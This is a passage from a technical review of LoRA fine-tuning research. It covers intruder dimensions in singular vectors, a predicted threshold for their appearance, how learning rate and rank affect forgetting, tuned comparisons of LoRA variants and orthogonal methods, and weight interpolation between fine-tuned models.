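A vector can have a low cosine with every output direction of a square pretrained matrix, even though those directions ordinarily form a full basis. For example, if the basis is the 4,096 coordinate axes, the vector (1, …, 1)/√4096 has length 1 and a cosine of 1/64, or about 0.016, with each axis. The squared cosines of a unit vector with a full basis always add up to 1, so at least one cosine must be 1/64 or larger in absolute value, but none has to be much larger. For a random unit vector, the largest is typically about 0.06. An intruder is therefore a mixture of many pretrained directions, with no single one dominating, and still lies within the space they span.

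LoRA can put such a mixture at the top of the ranking, as a small example shows. Let W₀ be diagonal, with 4,096 entries evenly spaced from 1 to 2, so that its singular vectors are the coordinate axes. Let v be the vector (1, …, 1)/64, and add the rank-one update 3vvᵀ. The new matrix stretches v by a factor of about 4.5 and any input perpendicular to v by at most 2. Its top singular vector is therefore close to v and has a cosine below 0.02 with every axis.

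With 0.02vvᵀ instead, the top singular vector's cosine with the old top axis stays above 0.99. But a strength of 0.2 is enough to produce an intruder, a top singular vector whose cosine with every axis is at most about 0.19. Although 0.2 is only a tenth of W₀'s largest singular value, the singular values just below 2 are so close together that a weak update can mix their vectors.

LoRA tends to concentrate its update in this way because the singular values of the product BA are usually more unequal than those of B or A alone. When Shuttleworth and colleagues gave A equal singular values, froze it and trained only B, the number of high-ranking intruder dimensions fell sharply.

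### Shrinking the intruders

Fine-tuning often damages abilities the model already had, which researchers call forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting in RoBERTa as the rise in the model's loss on a sample of its pretraining text. In one series of rank-8 runs on MNLI with different learning rates, the number of intruders and this loss had a rank correlation of 0.971. But a higher learning rate could increase both without the intruders causing any forgetting, so the team also changed the intruders directly.

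In each matrix that had an intruder, they took the highest-ranking one, with singular value σ and vectors u and v, and multiplied its contribution by λ:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ = 1 leaves the model unchanged, and λ = 0 removes the intruder dimension. The table shows some of the results as percentage changes from the unmodified LoRA model, with forgetting again measured as the rise in pretraining loss.

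| Model and task | Rank | λ | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.5 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 64 | 0.3 | −5.0% | −12.7% |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7% | −13.3% |

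A moderate reduction often removed much of the forgetting with almost no loss of task accuracy. Stronger reductions lowered accuracy more, especially at low ranks, so the intruders carry some of the learned behavior but are larger than the task requires. Raising λ above 1 increased forgetting and, up to 1.5, barely changed accuracy.

As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank a neighboring pretrained direction in the RoBERTa models. Forgetting increased and accuracy fell faster, so the models don't simply withstand changes to any strong direction. But this doesn't show that intruders are worse than the rest of the LoRA update, because shrinking an intruder undoes part of fine-tuning, while shrinking a pretrained direction further damages the original matrix. A closer control would shrink some other part of ΔW by the same amount.

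### The strength at which intruders appear

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong a LoRA update has to be before it produces an intruder. They multiplied trained updates by a number s, so that s = 1 is the adapter as trained, and predicted the smallest s at which an intruder appears:

s* = θ / t

Here t is the largest singular value of the trained update (α/r)BA, and θ is a critical strength that depends only on the pretrained matrix. For a square matrix with p singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, it satisfies

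1/θ = (1/p) · Σᵢ z / (z² − σᵢ²)

with z slightly above σ₁. The derivation assumes that the update's directions are random relative to those of W₀. If nearly all singular values are much smaller than the largest, θ is close to σ₁. If many of them lie just below σ₁, the sum is larger and a weaker update suffices, as in the diagonal example.

Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven base models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They varied s for 9,840 matrices and recorded the value at which the first intruder appeared, with ε = 0.5 and k = 10. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value for 82.2% of matrices.

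That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Thresholds within one adapter are similar, so guessing the adapter's median threshold for every matrix scores 83%, although this requires measuring the thresholds first. Setting θ = σ₁ scores 71%. The result also depends on the choice of z. Varying z over a reasonable range changes θ by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in the typical matrix of most models, which is about the tolerance of the test.

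Other results support the approach more strongly. At s = 1, the formula distinguished matrices with intruders from those without, with an average AUC of 0.89 (0.5 is chance). Xie and Alanwar also computed a second version of θ that ignores isolated large singular values. The geometric mean of the two versions put 98% of matrices within a factor of two. They chose this combination after seeing their own adapters, but it did as well on six adapters that other people had trained.

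In trained models, intruder dimensions appeared at a lower strength than the formula predicts, typically by a factor of 1.2 on Qwen and Mistral and 1.5 on Llama. About half of the discrepancy arises because the formula assumes random directions, while trained updates are not randomly oriented relative to W₀. Much of the rest arises because an adapter has r singular components and any of them can cross the threshold first.

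Xie and Alanwar also used the threshold to test more closely whether intruders cause forgetting. They strengthened the update only in matrices above their predicted thresholds, or only in those below, and kept the total size of the change equal. In a rank-256 adapter for Mistral, at s = 2, perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how poorly the model predicts it) rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they strengthened the matrices above the thresholds, and to 39 when they strengthened those below. On Qwen, at s = 4, the increases were 4.20 and 2.69, and the ratio between the two increases was also about 1.5 on Llama.

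On Mistral, then, the size of an update matters less than where it falls relative to the threshold, but on the other two models most of the damage occurs even without the matrices above the threshold. All these tests used updates at least twice as strong as the trained ones.

Full fine-tuning on the same data for the same number of steps spread the updates over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. The strongest component typically had only 0.5% of the critical strength in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama. Xie and Alanwar attribute the absence of intruders to this spreading.

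Spreading the update over many directions probably isn't the whole explanation. An update spread evenly over 385 directions has a strongest component about 20 times weaker than an update of the same total size in a single direction. But in one of the LoRA adapters for Qwen, the typical matrix was at about a quarter of its threshold, which is roughly 50 times the value for full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned updates were therefore probably smaller overall too, unless much of their strength lay along the leading pretrained directions, which this measurement left out.

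### Objections to the cosine definition

In *VeFA*, Wang, Gu and Huang (2026) object that the cosine between singular vectors can change even when the model's function does not. Suppose a network's first layer has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). Swapping these rows and making the matching swap in the next layer only renumbers two hidden neurons, so every output stays the same and nothing is forgotten. But the largest cosine between an old and a new output direction of the first layer is only about 0.74, so with ε = 0.9, both new directions would count as intruders.

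The example shows that a low cosine alone does not imply forgetting. In practice, though, fine-tuned models share a starting point, which removes most of this problem, as it does when comparing raw weights.

Wang and colleagues propose to compare subspaces instead. They keep the leading output directions of W₀ that together hold most of its squared singular values, and call the space that these directions span S₀. A unit vector u from the output space of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

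‖P₀u‖² < ε

where P₀ projects onto S₀. This definition tests something different. In the models that Wang and colleagues examined, about two thirds of the directions held more than 99% of the squared singular values. If S₀ consists of two thirds of all directions, a random vector keeps about two thirds of its squared length after projection. It would be an intruder under the cosine definition but not under this one, unless ε were very high.

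The subspace definition does not generally avoid the problem of renumbering either, although Wang and colleagues say it does. In their example, the first output direction accounts for over 99% of the total of the squared singular values. If S₀ contains only that direction, swapping the rows rotates S₀, and the cosine between the old and new S₀ is again 0.74. Renumbering does not affect the definition when S₀ is the whole output space, but then no direction can be an intruder.

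Wang and colleagues found that projecting LoRA updates onto S₀ often restored some of the lost performance on other tasks, but projection also makes an update smaller. Xie and Alanwar add that testing whether an update stays within a pretrained subspace can't explain the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning, since neither method restricts updates to such a subspace.

The choice of k and ε also matters. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, compared all the input directions of each matrix instead of the top ten output directions, and required a cosine of at least 0.9 for a match. They trained only one type of MLP matrix in the half-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a mixture of mathematics, translation and Hausa instructions. Weighted by singular value, directions without a match made up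 96% of the total after LoRA and 94% after unrestricted training of the same matrices, so the two methods look almost alike by this measure.

The exact percentages are somewhat arbitrary because the matrices have many more inputs than outputs, which leaves most input directions with a singular value of zero and no unique basis. VeRA scored zero in this experiment, though it had produced intruders in Shuttleworth and colleagues' runs. It had barely learned the new material here, so there was little change to detect.

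Sawada and Goyal also measured forgetting after adding a penalty that made LoRA spread its update more evenly over the available rank. The share of unmatched directions rose slightly, to 97%, but perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 19.6 to about 14.6, a sign of less forgetting, and the model fitted the new data a little better. The number of new directions therefore does not determine how much a model forgets. The strength of each direction may matter more, though Sawada and Goyal note that their experiments do not separate the effect of spreading the update evenly from the effect of limiting its size.

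### Rank, scale and learning rate

Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute intruders partly to LoRA's low rank, because they found fewer at high ranks. In their RoBERTa runs, however, the learning rate changed along with the rank. They set α = 2r and kept the product of α and the learning rate constant, so the rank-64 model's learning rate was 1/64 of the rank-1 model's. In a separate test at rank 8, higher learning rates led to more intruders, while final accuracy stayed similar.

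Xie and Alanwar varied the settings one at a time for Mistral-7B on mathematics. They used α = 2r in every run, including one with rsLoRA, a variant that multiplies BA by α/√r instead of α/r.

| Rank | Learning rate | Multiplier of BA | Matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 49% |
| 64 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 66% |
| 256 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 91% |
| 256 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 27% |
| 256 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 3% |
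| 256 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 0% |
| 64 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 16 (rsLoRA) | 96% |

At a fixed learning rate, intruders became more common as rank increased, the opposite of the trend in RoBERTa. AdamW's steps for the entries of A and B don't shrink as rank rises, and a higher rank adds more terms to BA, so BA's strongest component can grow. The decline in RoBERTa may therefore be due more to the falling learning rate than to the rising rank. Xie and Alanwar tested ranks only up to 256, so their results don't show why the rank-2,048 LLaMA2-7B model had no intruders.

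The effect of α is similarly hard to isolate. When Shuttleworth and colleagues used α = 8 at every rank instead of α = 2r, accuracy on the tasks stayed about the same, but even high-rank models had intruders and forgot more. A smaller α alone should weaken the update, but if they again kept the product of α and the learning rate constant, the rank-64 model's learning rate was 16 times higher with α = 8 than with α = 128. The updates were also more concentrated with α = 8. At rank 768, their effective rank, which estimates how many directions carry most of the change, stayed below 100, compared with above 100 for α = 2r and above 400 for full fine-tuning.

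The choice of base model matters about as much. The same rank-256 recipe produced an intruder in 91% of Mistral's matrices, between 8% and 17% of Qwen's and Llama's, and none of OLMo-2's.

On this evidence, intruders are common with typical LoRA settings but not necessary for learning with LoRA. Halving the learning rate on Mistral at rank 256 reduced the share of matrices with intruders from 91% to 27%, while accuracy on GSM8K rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. LoRA always limits the change to r directions, so any large change must be concentrated in them, whereas full fine-tuning can spread the same amount of change over hundreds of directions.

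Shuttleworth and colleagues trained all their fully fine-tuned RoBERTa models at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, while their LoRA runs used rates from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. It therefore remains unclear how full fine-tuning would behave at rates high enough to make its updates as large as LoRA's.

A LoRA model without intruders may still have changed differently from a fully fine-tuned one. The intruder count covers only the strongest output directions, and two updates can leave all of these nearly in place while changing the rest of the matrix quite differently.

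### When LoRA forgets less

Biderman and colleagues had found that LoRA both learned less and forgot less, so its better retention might have reflected only weaker learning. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared RoBERTa models with nearly equal task scores, and LoRA at α = 2r still forgot less than full fine-tuning on all six tasks. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026), CLIP fully fine-tuned on satellite images reached 97.2% accuracy on them but kept only 41.2% of its earlier accuracy on the everyday objects of CIFAR-100. With LoRA, it reached 95.2% and kept 86.4%. Li and colleagues compared six restricted methods and found that LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings.

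LoRA does not always forget less than full fine-tuning. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), the two methods learned almost exactly the same amount from each of several question sets when training Qwen2.5-1.5B. Forgetting was 20.1% with LoRA and 21.4% with full fine-tuning on one set, and 50.4% with LoRA and 46.5% with full fine-tuning on another. These runs used plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, which is unusual for LoRA. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' tests at rank 8, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning when the learning rate was high.

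The evidence conflicts on whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when a model is trained on several tasks in a row. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on their six tasks one after another, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and fastest at low ranks, where each new task added its own intruder dimensions. But *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average forgetting of 0.6% for LoRA and 19.9% for full fine-tuning in BERT, a similar model. Those LoRA models ended with lower average accuracy, 59.5% compared with 64.5%, so some of their advantage may come from learning less.

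Many of these comparisons use one learning rate per method, often the one that gives the best score on the new task. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that researchers should instead tune every method by the same criteria, counting both new learning and retention. In the CLIP experiments, raising the learning rate lowered the retention of full fine-tuning on satellite images from 55.0% to 3.7%.

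Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared the methods across a range of learning rates and at several points during training. They used GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B, and did full fine-tuning with the same optimizer used to pretrain the model. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. When they kept only the learning rate that was best for the new task, they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' finding that LoRA forgets less. Lowering the learning rate of full fine-tuning could also make it learn less and forget less.

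## Six LoRA and orthogonal methods under one tuning protocol

A poorly chosen learning rate can also make LoRA, its variants and orthogonal fine-tuning look more different than they are. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li and colleagues therefore tuned the rate separately for LoRA, DoRA, PiSSA, MiLoRA, OFT and HRA. The six methods then reached similar task scores. OFT and HRA, unlike the other four, cannot change a matrix's singular values, but the ability to change them contributed almost nothing to the scores. The methods did differ in how much the model forgot and in which parts of the weight matrices held the new behavior.

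### How a shared learning rate favors one method

The best learning rate depends on how sharply the loss curves. Suppose that along some direction the loss is ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The slope is λx, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns x into (1 − ηλ)x. If ηλ is far below 1, each step makes little progress. If it exceeds 2, each step moves farther from the minimum. A method that starts in a region with ten times the curvature therefore needs a learning rate about ten times lower.

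PiSSA is such a method. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest curvature of the loss at the start of training in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. In the query matrices of its attention layers, this curvature was typically about ten times as high for PiSSA as for LoRA. PiSSA's best learning rate was about a tenth of LoRA's. The likely reason is that PiSSA's factors, A and B, start out large. A change δB in B changes the weights by δB·A, so the same step in one factor moves the weights further when the other is large.

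When Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B on mathematics at rank 128, which of the two methods scored higher depended on the learning rate. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Learning rate | LoRA accuracy | PiSSA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 19.8% | 15.5% |

PiSSA looks far better than LoRA at the lowest of these learning rates and far worse at the highest, but with each method at its best rate, the gap is 0.2 points. Comparing measurements inside the model at a single rate can mislead in the same way. At a shared rate, PiSSA takes larger effective steps than LoRA, so it may change the weights more and forget more even if the two methods learn in the same way.

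With tuned learning rates, Lee and colleagues found LoRA and nine variants within 0.84 points of each other on Qwen3-0.6B. On larger models, up to Llama-2-13B, LoRA and four variants differed by at most 1.8 points at rank 128. When they varied the rank on Gemma-3-1B, the largest gap was 2.15 points, on coding at rank 4. A study by He and colleagues likewise found that LoRA with suitable settings matched or beat most of 20 variants. LoRA-One, which sets its starting values from the gradient, may be an exception. Lee and colleagues mention a study that varied the learning rate and in which LoRA-One scored about two points higher than LoRA. Lee and colleagues did not test forgetting.

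Some variants are plain LoRA with different settings. LoRA+ trains B at λ times the learning rate of A, so B grows λ times as fast under the Adam optimizer. Multiplying α by λ in plain LoRA has the same effect on the product BA. The *Atlas* of Li, Yang and colleagues proves that the two training runs are identical in exact arithmetic if B starts at zero and there is no weight decay or gradient clipping.

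Full fine-tuning needs its own learning rate too. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 across a range of learning rates. LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. With each method at its best rate, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as it adapted the MLP matrices and not only the attention matrices. LoRA learned less efficiently once the data exceeded what the adapter could store. The study did not test variants such as PiSSA.

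Published comparisons seldom report this kind of tuning. Lee and colleagues surveyed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 gave results at a single fixed learning rate. Li and colleagues reviewed a separate set of 64 papers, of which only 25 clearly matched the data, the adapted matrices and the number of trained parameters in a main comparison. None documented all of this along with repeated runs, a stated range of learning rates and a learning rate chosen separately for each method. Most of the remaining papers were unclear, which doesn't show that their authors skipped these steps.

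### The experiment

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 mathematics examples. They tested each method at three sizes, with about 18, 38 and 75 million trained parameters. Every method adapted the same attention and MLP matrices and trained for 625 steps. For each method and size, they tried five learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, with three seeds per rate. They chose the rate with the best average accuracy on 1,000 held-out GSM8K problems, then scored the chosen models on the official test problems.

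They made a similar comparison on Python coding at one size. In a third comparison, they trained the image generator FLUX.2-klein-base-4B to depict a particular cat from 14 pictures, testing four sizes and eight learning rates.

On Qwen, every method at every size scored between 82.6% and 83.9% on the GSM8K test. On Llama, all scores were between about 70% and 72%, except for HRA at its smallest size, which reached only 67.6%. HRA's best learning rate on Llama was the highest in the original range, so Li and colleagues extended the range. At 3 × 10⁻³, the smallest HRA models reached 70.2%. So even in this careful design, the largest gap in task scores came mostly from the range of learning rates.

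### Hyperspherical energy

Hyperspherical energy condenses into one number the angles between neurons that Qiu and colleagues wanted OFT to preserve. Scale each row of the matrix to length 1, so that every neuron becomes a point ŵᵢ on a sphere, and add up the inverse distances between the points:

H(W) = Σ 1/‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖, over all i ≠ j

The electric energy of equal charges on a sphere has the same form. H is low when the neurons are spread out and high when many of them point in similar directions. For two neurons, H is 1 if they point in opposite directions and 1.41 if they are perpendicular.

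OFT preserves H as well as the singular values. A transformation that preserves the singular values can still change H. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 2) has singular values 2 and 1. Rotating its output by 45 degrees keeps those values but changes the angle between the rows from 90 to 127 degrees, which changes H.

LoRA gives no guarantee for either quantity, but Li and colleagues found that it hardly changes H. At the largest sizes, H changed by less than 0.01% on average in every model they trained, regardless of method.

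This is weak evidence that LoRA preserves the arrangement of the neurons. In a large matrix, most pairs of rows are nearly perpendicular, so almost every term in the sum is close to 1/√2. Two unrelated random 4,096 by 4,096 matrices would typically differ in H by less than 0.001%. The change in the cosine between each pair of rows is a more sensitive measure. After LoRA on Llama, the root mean square of this change was about 0.001. That is some 30 times the value for OFT, and the OFT value probably comes from rounding. Cosines between random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically only about 0.016 in size, so LoRA's change is small but not negligible.

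### Why singular values barely move

A small update ΔW changes the singular value σᵢ by approximately

uᵢᵀ ΔW vᵢ

This is the component of ΔW along the matrix uᵢvᵢᵀ. An m by n matrix can change in mn perpendicular directions, and only min(m, n) of them have this form. A small change in any other direction rotates the singular vectors and barely changes the singular values. For example, in the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), adding 0.1 to the entry 3 raises one singular value by 0.1, but adding 0.1 to the upper right entry changes neither singular value by more than 0.002.

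If ΔW has no preferred orientation, its squared length is spread evenly over all mn directions. The share that reaches the singular values is min(m, n)/mn, which equals 1/max(m, n). Taking the square root gives the expected ratio of lengths:

‖change in the singular values‖ / ‖ΔW‖ ≈ 1/√max(m, n)

For a matrix 4,096 wide, this is 1/64, or about 1.6%. Li and colleagues prove the result for small updates and show that it also holds for low-rank updates with random directions.

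In the largest Llama models, the measured ratio was 3.4% for LoRA, 2.7% for DoRA, 3.9% for PiSSA and 11.1% for MiLoRA. Trained updates therefore change the singular values more than random ones would, but they still mostly turn the singular vectors. Which singular values change most depends on where training starts. In MiLoRA, which starts from the smallest singular components, about 95% of the squared change in singular values fell in the smallest third, while in PiSSA more than 99% fell in the largest third.

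The ratio can be much higher when the update is large. For the smallest LoRA on Qwen, the tuning procedure selected the highest learning rate, 10⁻³. The update reached 8% of the length of the pretrained weights, and the ratio was 20.5%. The ratio was only 1.1% for the two larger LoRA sizes, which used far lower learning rates.

The small ratios do not indicate that LoRA and OFT make similar updates. A matrix with nearly unchanged singular values is nearly a rotated copy of W₀, but the copy needs separate rotations on the input and output sides, and OFT rotates only the input side. Random noise would also give a small ratio, even lower than LoRA's.

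### Putting the pretrained singular values back

Small changes in singular values could still matter for behavior, so Li and colleagues removed them. They decomposed each trained matrix into UΣVᵀ, kept its singular vectors and replaced Σ with the singular values of the pretrained matrix, Σ₀:

W = UΣ₀Vᵀ

They did this in all adapted matrices at once (196 in Qwen and 224 in Llama). As a control, they rebuilt each matrix with its trained singular values to catch errors from the decomposition itself.

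At the largest sizes, average accuracy on the 1,000 GSM8K problems used for tuning stayed within one point of the control for every method. Across the 108 language models tested, the largest change was 1.3 points. Even in the LoRA models with the 20.5% ratio, accuracy was 90.7% after the replacement and 90.6% in the control.

The reverse test, done on the image models, combined the trained singular values with the pretrained singular vectors. The generated cats looked barely more like the real cat than the base model's did. Their similarity score was about 0.36, compared with 0.59 to 0.70 after normal training.

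The behavior that LoRA, DoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA learned thus lies almost entirely in the singular vectors, as it must for OFT. None of these four methods depends on changing the singular values, which OFT cannot do. They may still depend on rotating the output directions uᵢ, which LoRA can change but OFT leaves fixed. The test did not rule this out, because it kept all of those rotations, along with the directions of any intruder dimensions.

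### Similar scores, unequal forgetting

Li and colleagues measured forgetting as the rise in the model's average loss per token on 200 Wikipedia articles. A rise of 0.05 means perplexity went up by about 5%. The table gives averages over three seeds at the largest size.

| Method | Accuracy, Llama | Forgetting, Llama | Accuracy, Qwen | Forgetting, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 71.9% | 0.049 | 83.7% | 0.004 |
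| DoRA | 72.0% | 0.051 | 83.1% | 0.005 |
| PiSSA | 70.3% | 0.065 | 83.2% | 0.011 |
| MiLoRA | 70.7% | 0.094 | 83.7% | 0.008 |
| OFT | 71.8% | 0.037 | 83.5% | 0.009 |
| HRA | 71.0% | 0.099 | 83.2% | 0.004 |

The standard deviation of Llama's accuracy across seeds was as high as 1.2 points, so most of the differences in accuracy between methods could be noise. Forgetting varied much less across seeds, and it differed between methods by more than a factor of two.

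Preserving the singular values exactly did not protect the models from forgetting. On Llama at this size, OFT caused the least forgetting and HRA the most, though both are orthogonal methods. LoRA caused the least forgetting in most settings. Its average rank among the six methods across mathematics, coding and images was 1.58, where 1 is the least forgetting. DoRA came next at 2.75, while OFT averaged 4.58 and PiSSA 5.25. DoRA had slightly higher task scores than LoRA in 10 of 14 comparisons, usually with somewhat more forgetting.

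LoRA kept its lead in most checks. When Li and colleagues chose each learning rate on two seeds and measured forgetting on the third, LoRA still had the least forgetting in 8 of 12 settings. Its average rank on forgetting worsened to 2.08, closer to DoRA's 2.50.

At equal learning rates and sizes, PiSSA caused more forgetting than every other method in all 39 language comparisons. Some of that must come from its larger effective steps, but even at its own best learning rate, PiSSA caused the most forgetting in both coding comparisons and in three of the six mathematics comparisons. In the smallest Llama models, its forgetting was 0.108, compared with 0.029 for LoRA, at nearly the same accuracy.

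The learning rate can still matter more than the method. The smallest LoRA on Qwen, trained at 10⁻³, forgot 0.024, the most of any method at that size. The next larger LoRA, trained at 10⁻⁵, forgot only 0.002 and scored almost the same on the test. Li and colleagues chose learning rates by task accuracy alone. Because accuracy barely differs between such models, a small difference in it can determine how much the selected model forgets.

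OFT's results on images depended on the measure. Li and colleagues taught the generator 28 objects with LoRA and with OFT, and the two methods reproduced the objects about equally well. LoRA changed the pictures for unrelated prompts less at all four sizes, but the model trained with OFT removed noise from ordinary photographs more accurately at three of them. Some of the software's approximate rotations in the image models differed from true rotations by as much as 11%, so the experiment did not always test exact OFT.

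### A benchmark that favors OFT

*PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include three of OFT's inventors, came to a different conclusion. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and on medicine, and measured forgetting as the points lost on general tests of instruction following, factual question answering and reasoning. The table shows the mathematics results for methods with 18 to 20 million trained parameters.

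| Model | Competition mathematics | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.3% | 47.0% |
| OFT | 46.9% | 44.4% |
| LoRA | 42.5% | 39.2% |
| MiLoRA | 42.6% | 37.6% |
| PiSSA | 44.5% | 24.8% |

OFT learned the most and forgot the least in Huang and colleagues' comparison, but they trained all restricted methods at one learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴, and ran each configuration once. When Li and colleagues tuned the methods on the same base model, OFT did best at rates between 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴, while PiSSA did best at 3 × 10⁻⁵ at every size. The shared rate may therefore have suited OFT and been several times too high for PiSSA. However, Li and colleagues' best rates may not apply to Huang and colleagues' setup, which used batches eight times as large, and larger batches usually need higher rates. The two studies also used different training data and measured forgetting differently.

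Other results in the benchmark suggest that some runs changed the model too much. On Llama-3.2-3B, PiSSA lowered mathematics accuracy from 27.8% to 0.7%, which looks like failed training. Even OFT rotated Qwen's weights too far. When Huang and colleagues partly undid the rotation after training, its scores rose to 48.1% on mathematics and 47.5% on the general tests. With reinforcement learning at a lower learning rate, LoRA reached 46.9% on mathematics and OFT reached 47.9%, and neither lost points on the general tests.

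Huang and colleagues also compared hidden states on the general tests before and after fine-tuning. At one representative location in the network, similarity to the pretrained model, measured by CKA, averaged 0.93 for OFT, 0.86 for LoRA, 0.87 for full fine-tuning and 0.44 for PiSSA. Models with lower CKA tended to forget more (correlation −0.76 over all models and locations). LoRA and full fine-tuning thus changed the hidden states by about the same amount, but possibly in different directions, because Huang and colleagues compared each model only with its base.

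### Which components carry the task and which carry the forgetting

Li and colleagues next asked where in each matrix the learned changes matter. They ordered the singular components by their pretrained singular values and split them into roughly equal dominant, intermediate and trailing groups. They then restored one group to its pretrained singular vectors and kept the trained vectors in the other two, using the pretrained singular values throughout.

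The table shows the results of restoring the dominant group in the largest models. The share of forgetting removed is the average fall in loss on Wikipedia text divided by the average forgetting.

| Method | Accuracy change, Llama | Forgetting removed, Llama | Accuracy change, Qwen | Forgetting removed, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | −27.4 points | 52% | −1.0 | 68% |
| DoRA | −27.0 | 45% | −0.2 | 57% |
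| PiSSA | −71.2 | 97% | −87.3 | 98% |
| MiLoRA | −5.8 | 52% | 0.0 | 49% |
| OFT | −19.0 | 93% | +1.0 | 76% |
| HRA | −11.1 | 90% | −77.6 | 82% |

Restoring the dominant components reduced average forgetting more than restoring either of the other two groups did, in all 42 combinations of method, model and size, and in 123 of the 126 individual models. The images showed the same pattern.

The dominant components have the largest singular values, so restoring them might reduce forgetting simply because it undoes more of the training. Li and colleagues checked the 17 combinations in which restoring another group changed the weights more than restoring the dominant group did. Restoring the dominant group still removed the most forgetting in all 17. These cases came only from LoRA, DoRA and MiLoRA, so the check does not cover PiSSA or the orthogonal methods.

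The components that produce the task gains, by contrast, differ between methods. PiSSA's gains lie in the dominant components. In the language models, keeping only those trained components preserved its accuracy to within a point, and keeping only the other two groups never did. For other methods, the result depended on the model and its size. With LoRA on Qwen, the dominant components alone were enough to preserve accuracy at the smallest size. At the middle size, neither the dominant components nor the other two groups combined were enough, and at the largest size either set was enough by itself. With MiLoRA on Llama, neither set was enough at any size.

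The six methods may have taught something simpler than solving mathematics problems. Restoring PiSSA's dominant components removes nearly all of its forgetting, so the restored model should be close to the pretrained one. The restored Qwen model scored about 4% and the restored Llama model scored zero. Yet in tests by Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35% of much harder problems before any fine-tuning. The restored models probably scored low because they did not give answers in the form the grader expected. If so, much of what all six methods taught was how to present an answer, which may be simple enough for several separate parts of the weights to hold.

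The method of restoring groups pairs the trained and pretrained components by their place in the ranking, but training can mix components with similar singular values. Li and colleagues moved the boundaries between groups to nearby gaps in the singular values to reduce this problem. The dominant group in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix also contains more than 1,300 directions, so two methods can both cause forgetting through this group while changing quite different directions within it. Li and colleagues did not calculate the cosine or any other measure of overlap between different methods' updates.

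## Interpolating between fine-tuned models

Two fine-tuned models can have similar scores and very different weight updates, so neither comparison is enough to tell whether they found the same solution. Another test is whether a model made by averaging their weights still works. Averaging two networks trained from separate random weights usually gives a much worse network, because each network's layers work only with each other. If the average of two fine-tuned models performs as well as the originals, their changes are at least compatible. Researchers therefore look for a loss barrier, which is a rise in loss along the line between the two models' weights, and take its absence as evidence that the models found the same solution.

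The evidence from straight low-loss lines is weaker for fine-tuned models because they share their pretraining. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes shared early training as one of two common conditions for such lines. The other is rearranging one model's neurons to match the other's.

### Full fine-tuning and bottleneck adapters

*Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (Qin, Qian et al., 2022) compares full fine-tuning with bottleneck adapters, small two-layer networks inserted between the frozen blocks of a transformer. Bottleneck adapters are a different method from LoRA, though people often call LoRA's matrices adapters too. Qin and colleagues trained T5-base, a text model with 220 million weights, on the entailment task MNLI and the reading task ReCoRD. They trained the models in pairs that differed in only one setting, then tested 24 evenly spaced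 models on the line between the two models in each pair.

When only the order of the training data differed, full fine-tuning and adapter tuning both gave well-connected pairs of models. On MNLI after 50,000 steps, the best point on the line between two full fine-tunes scored 87.9%, compared with 87.5% for the better endpoint. When the starting values differed, full fine-tunes still connected well, but accuracy dropped sharply on the line between two adapter models. The adapters had only 2.38% as many trained parameters, so Qin and colleagues suggested that training more parameters may improve connectivity.

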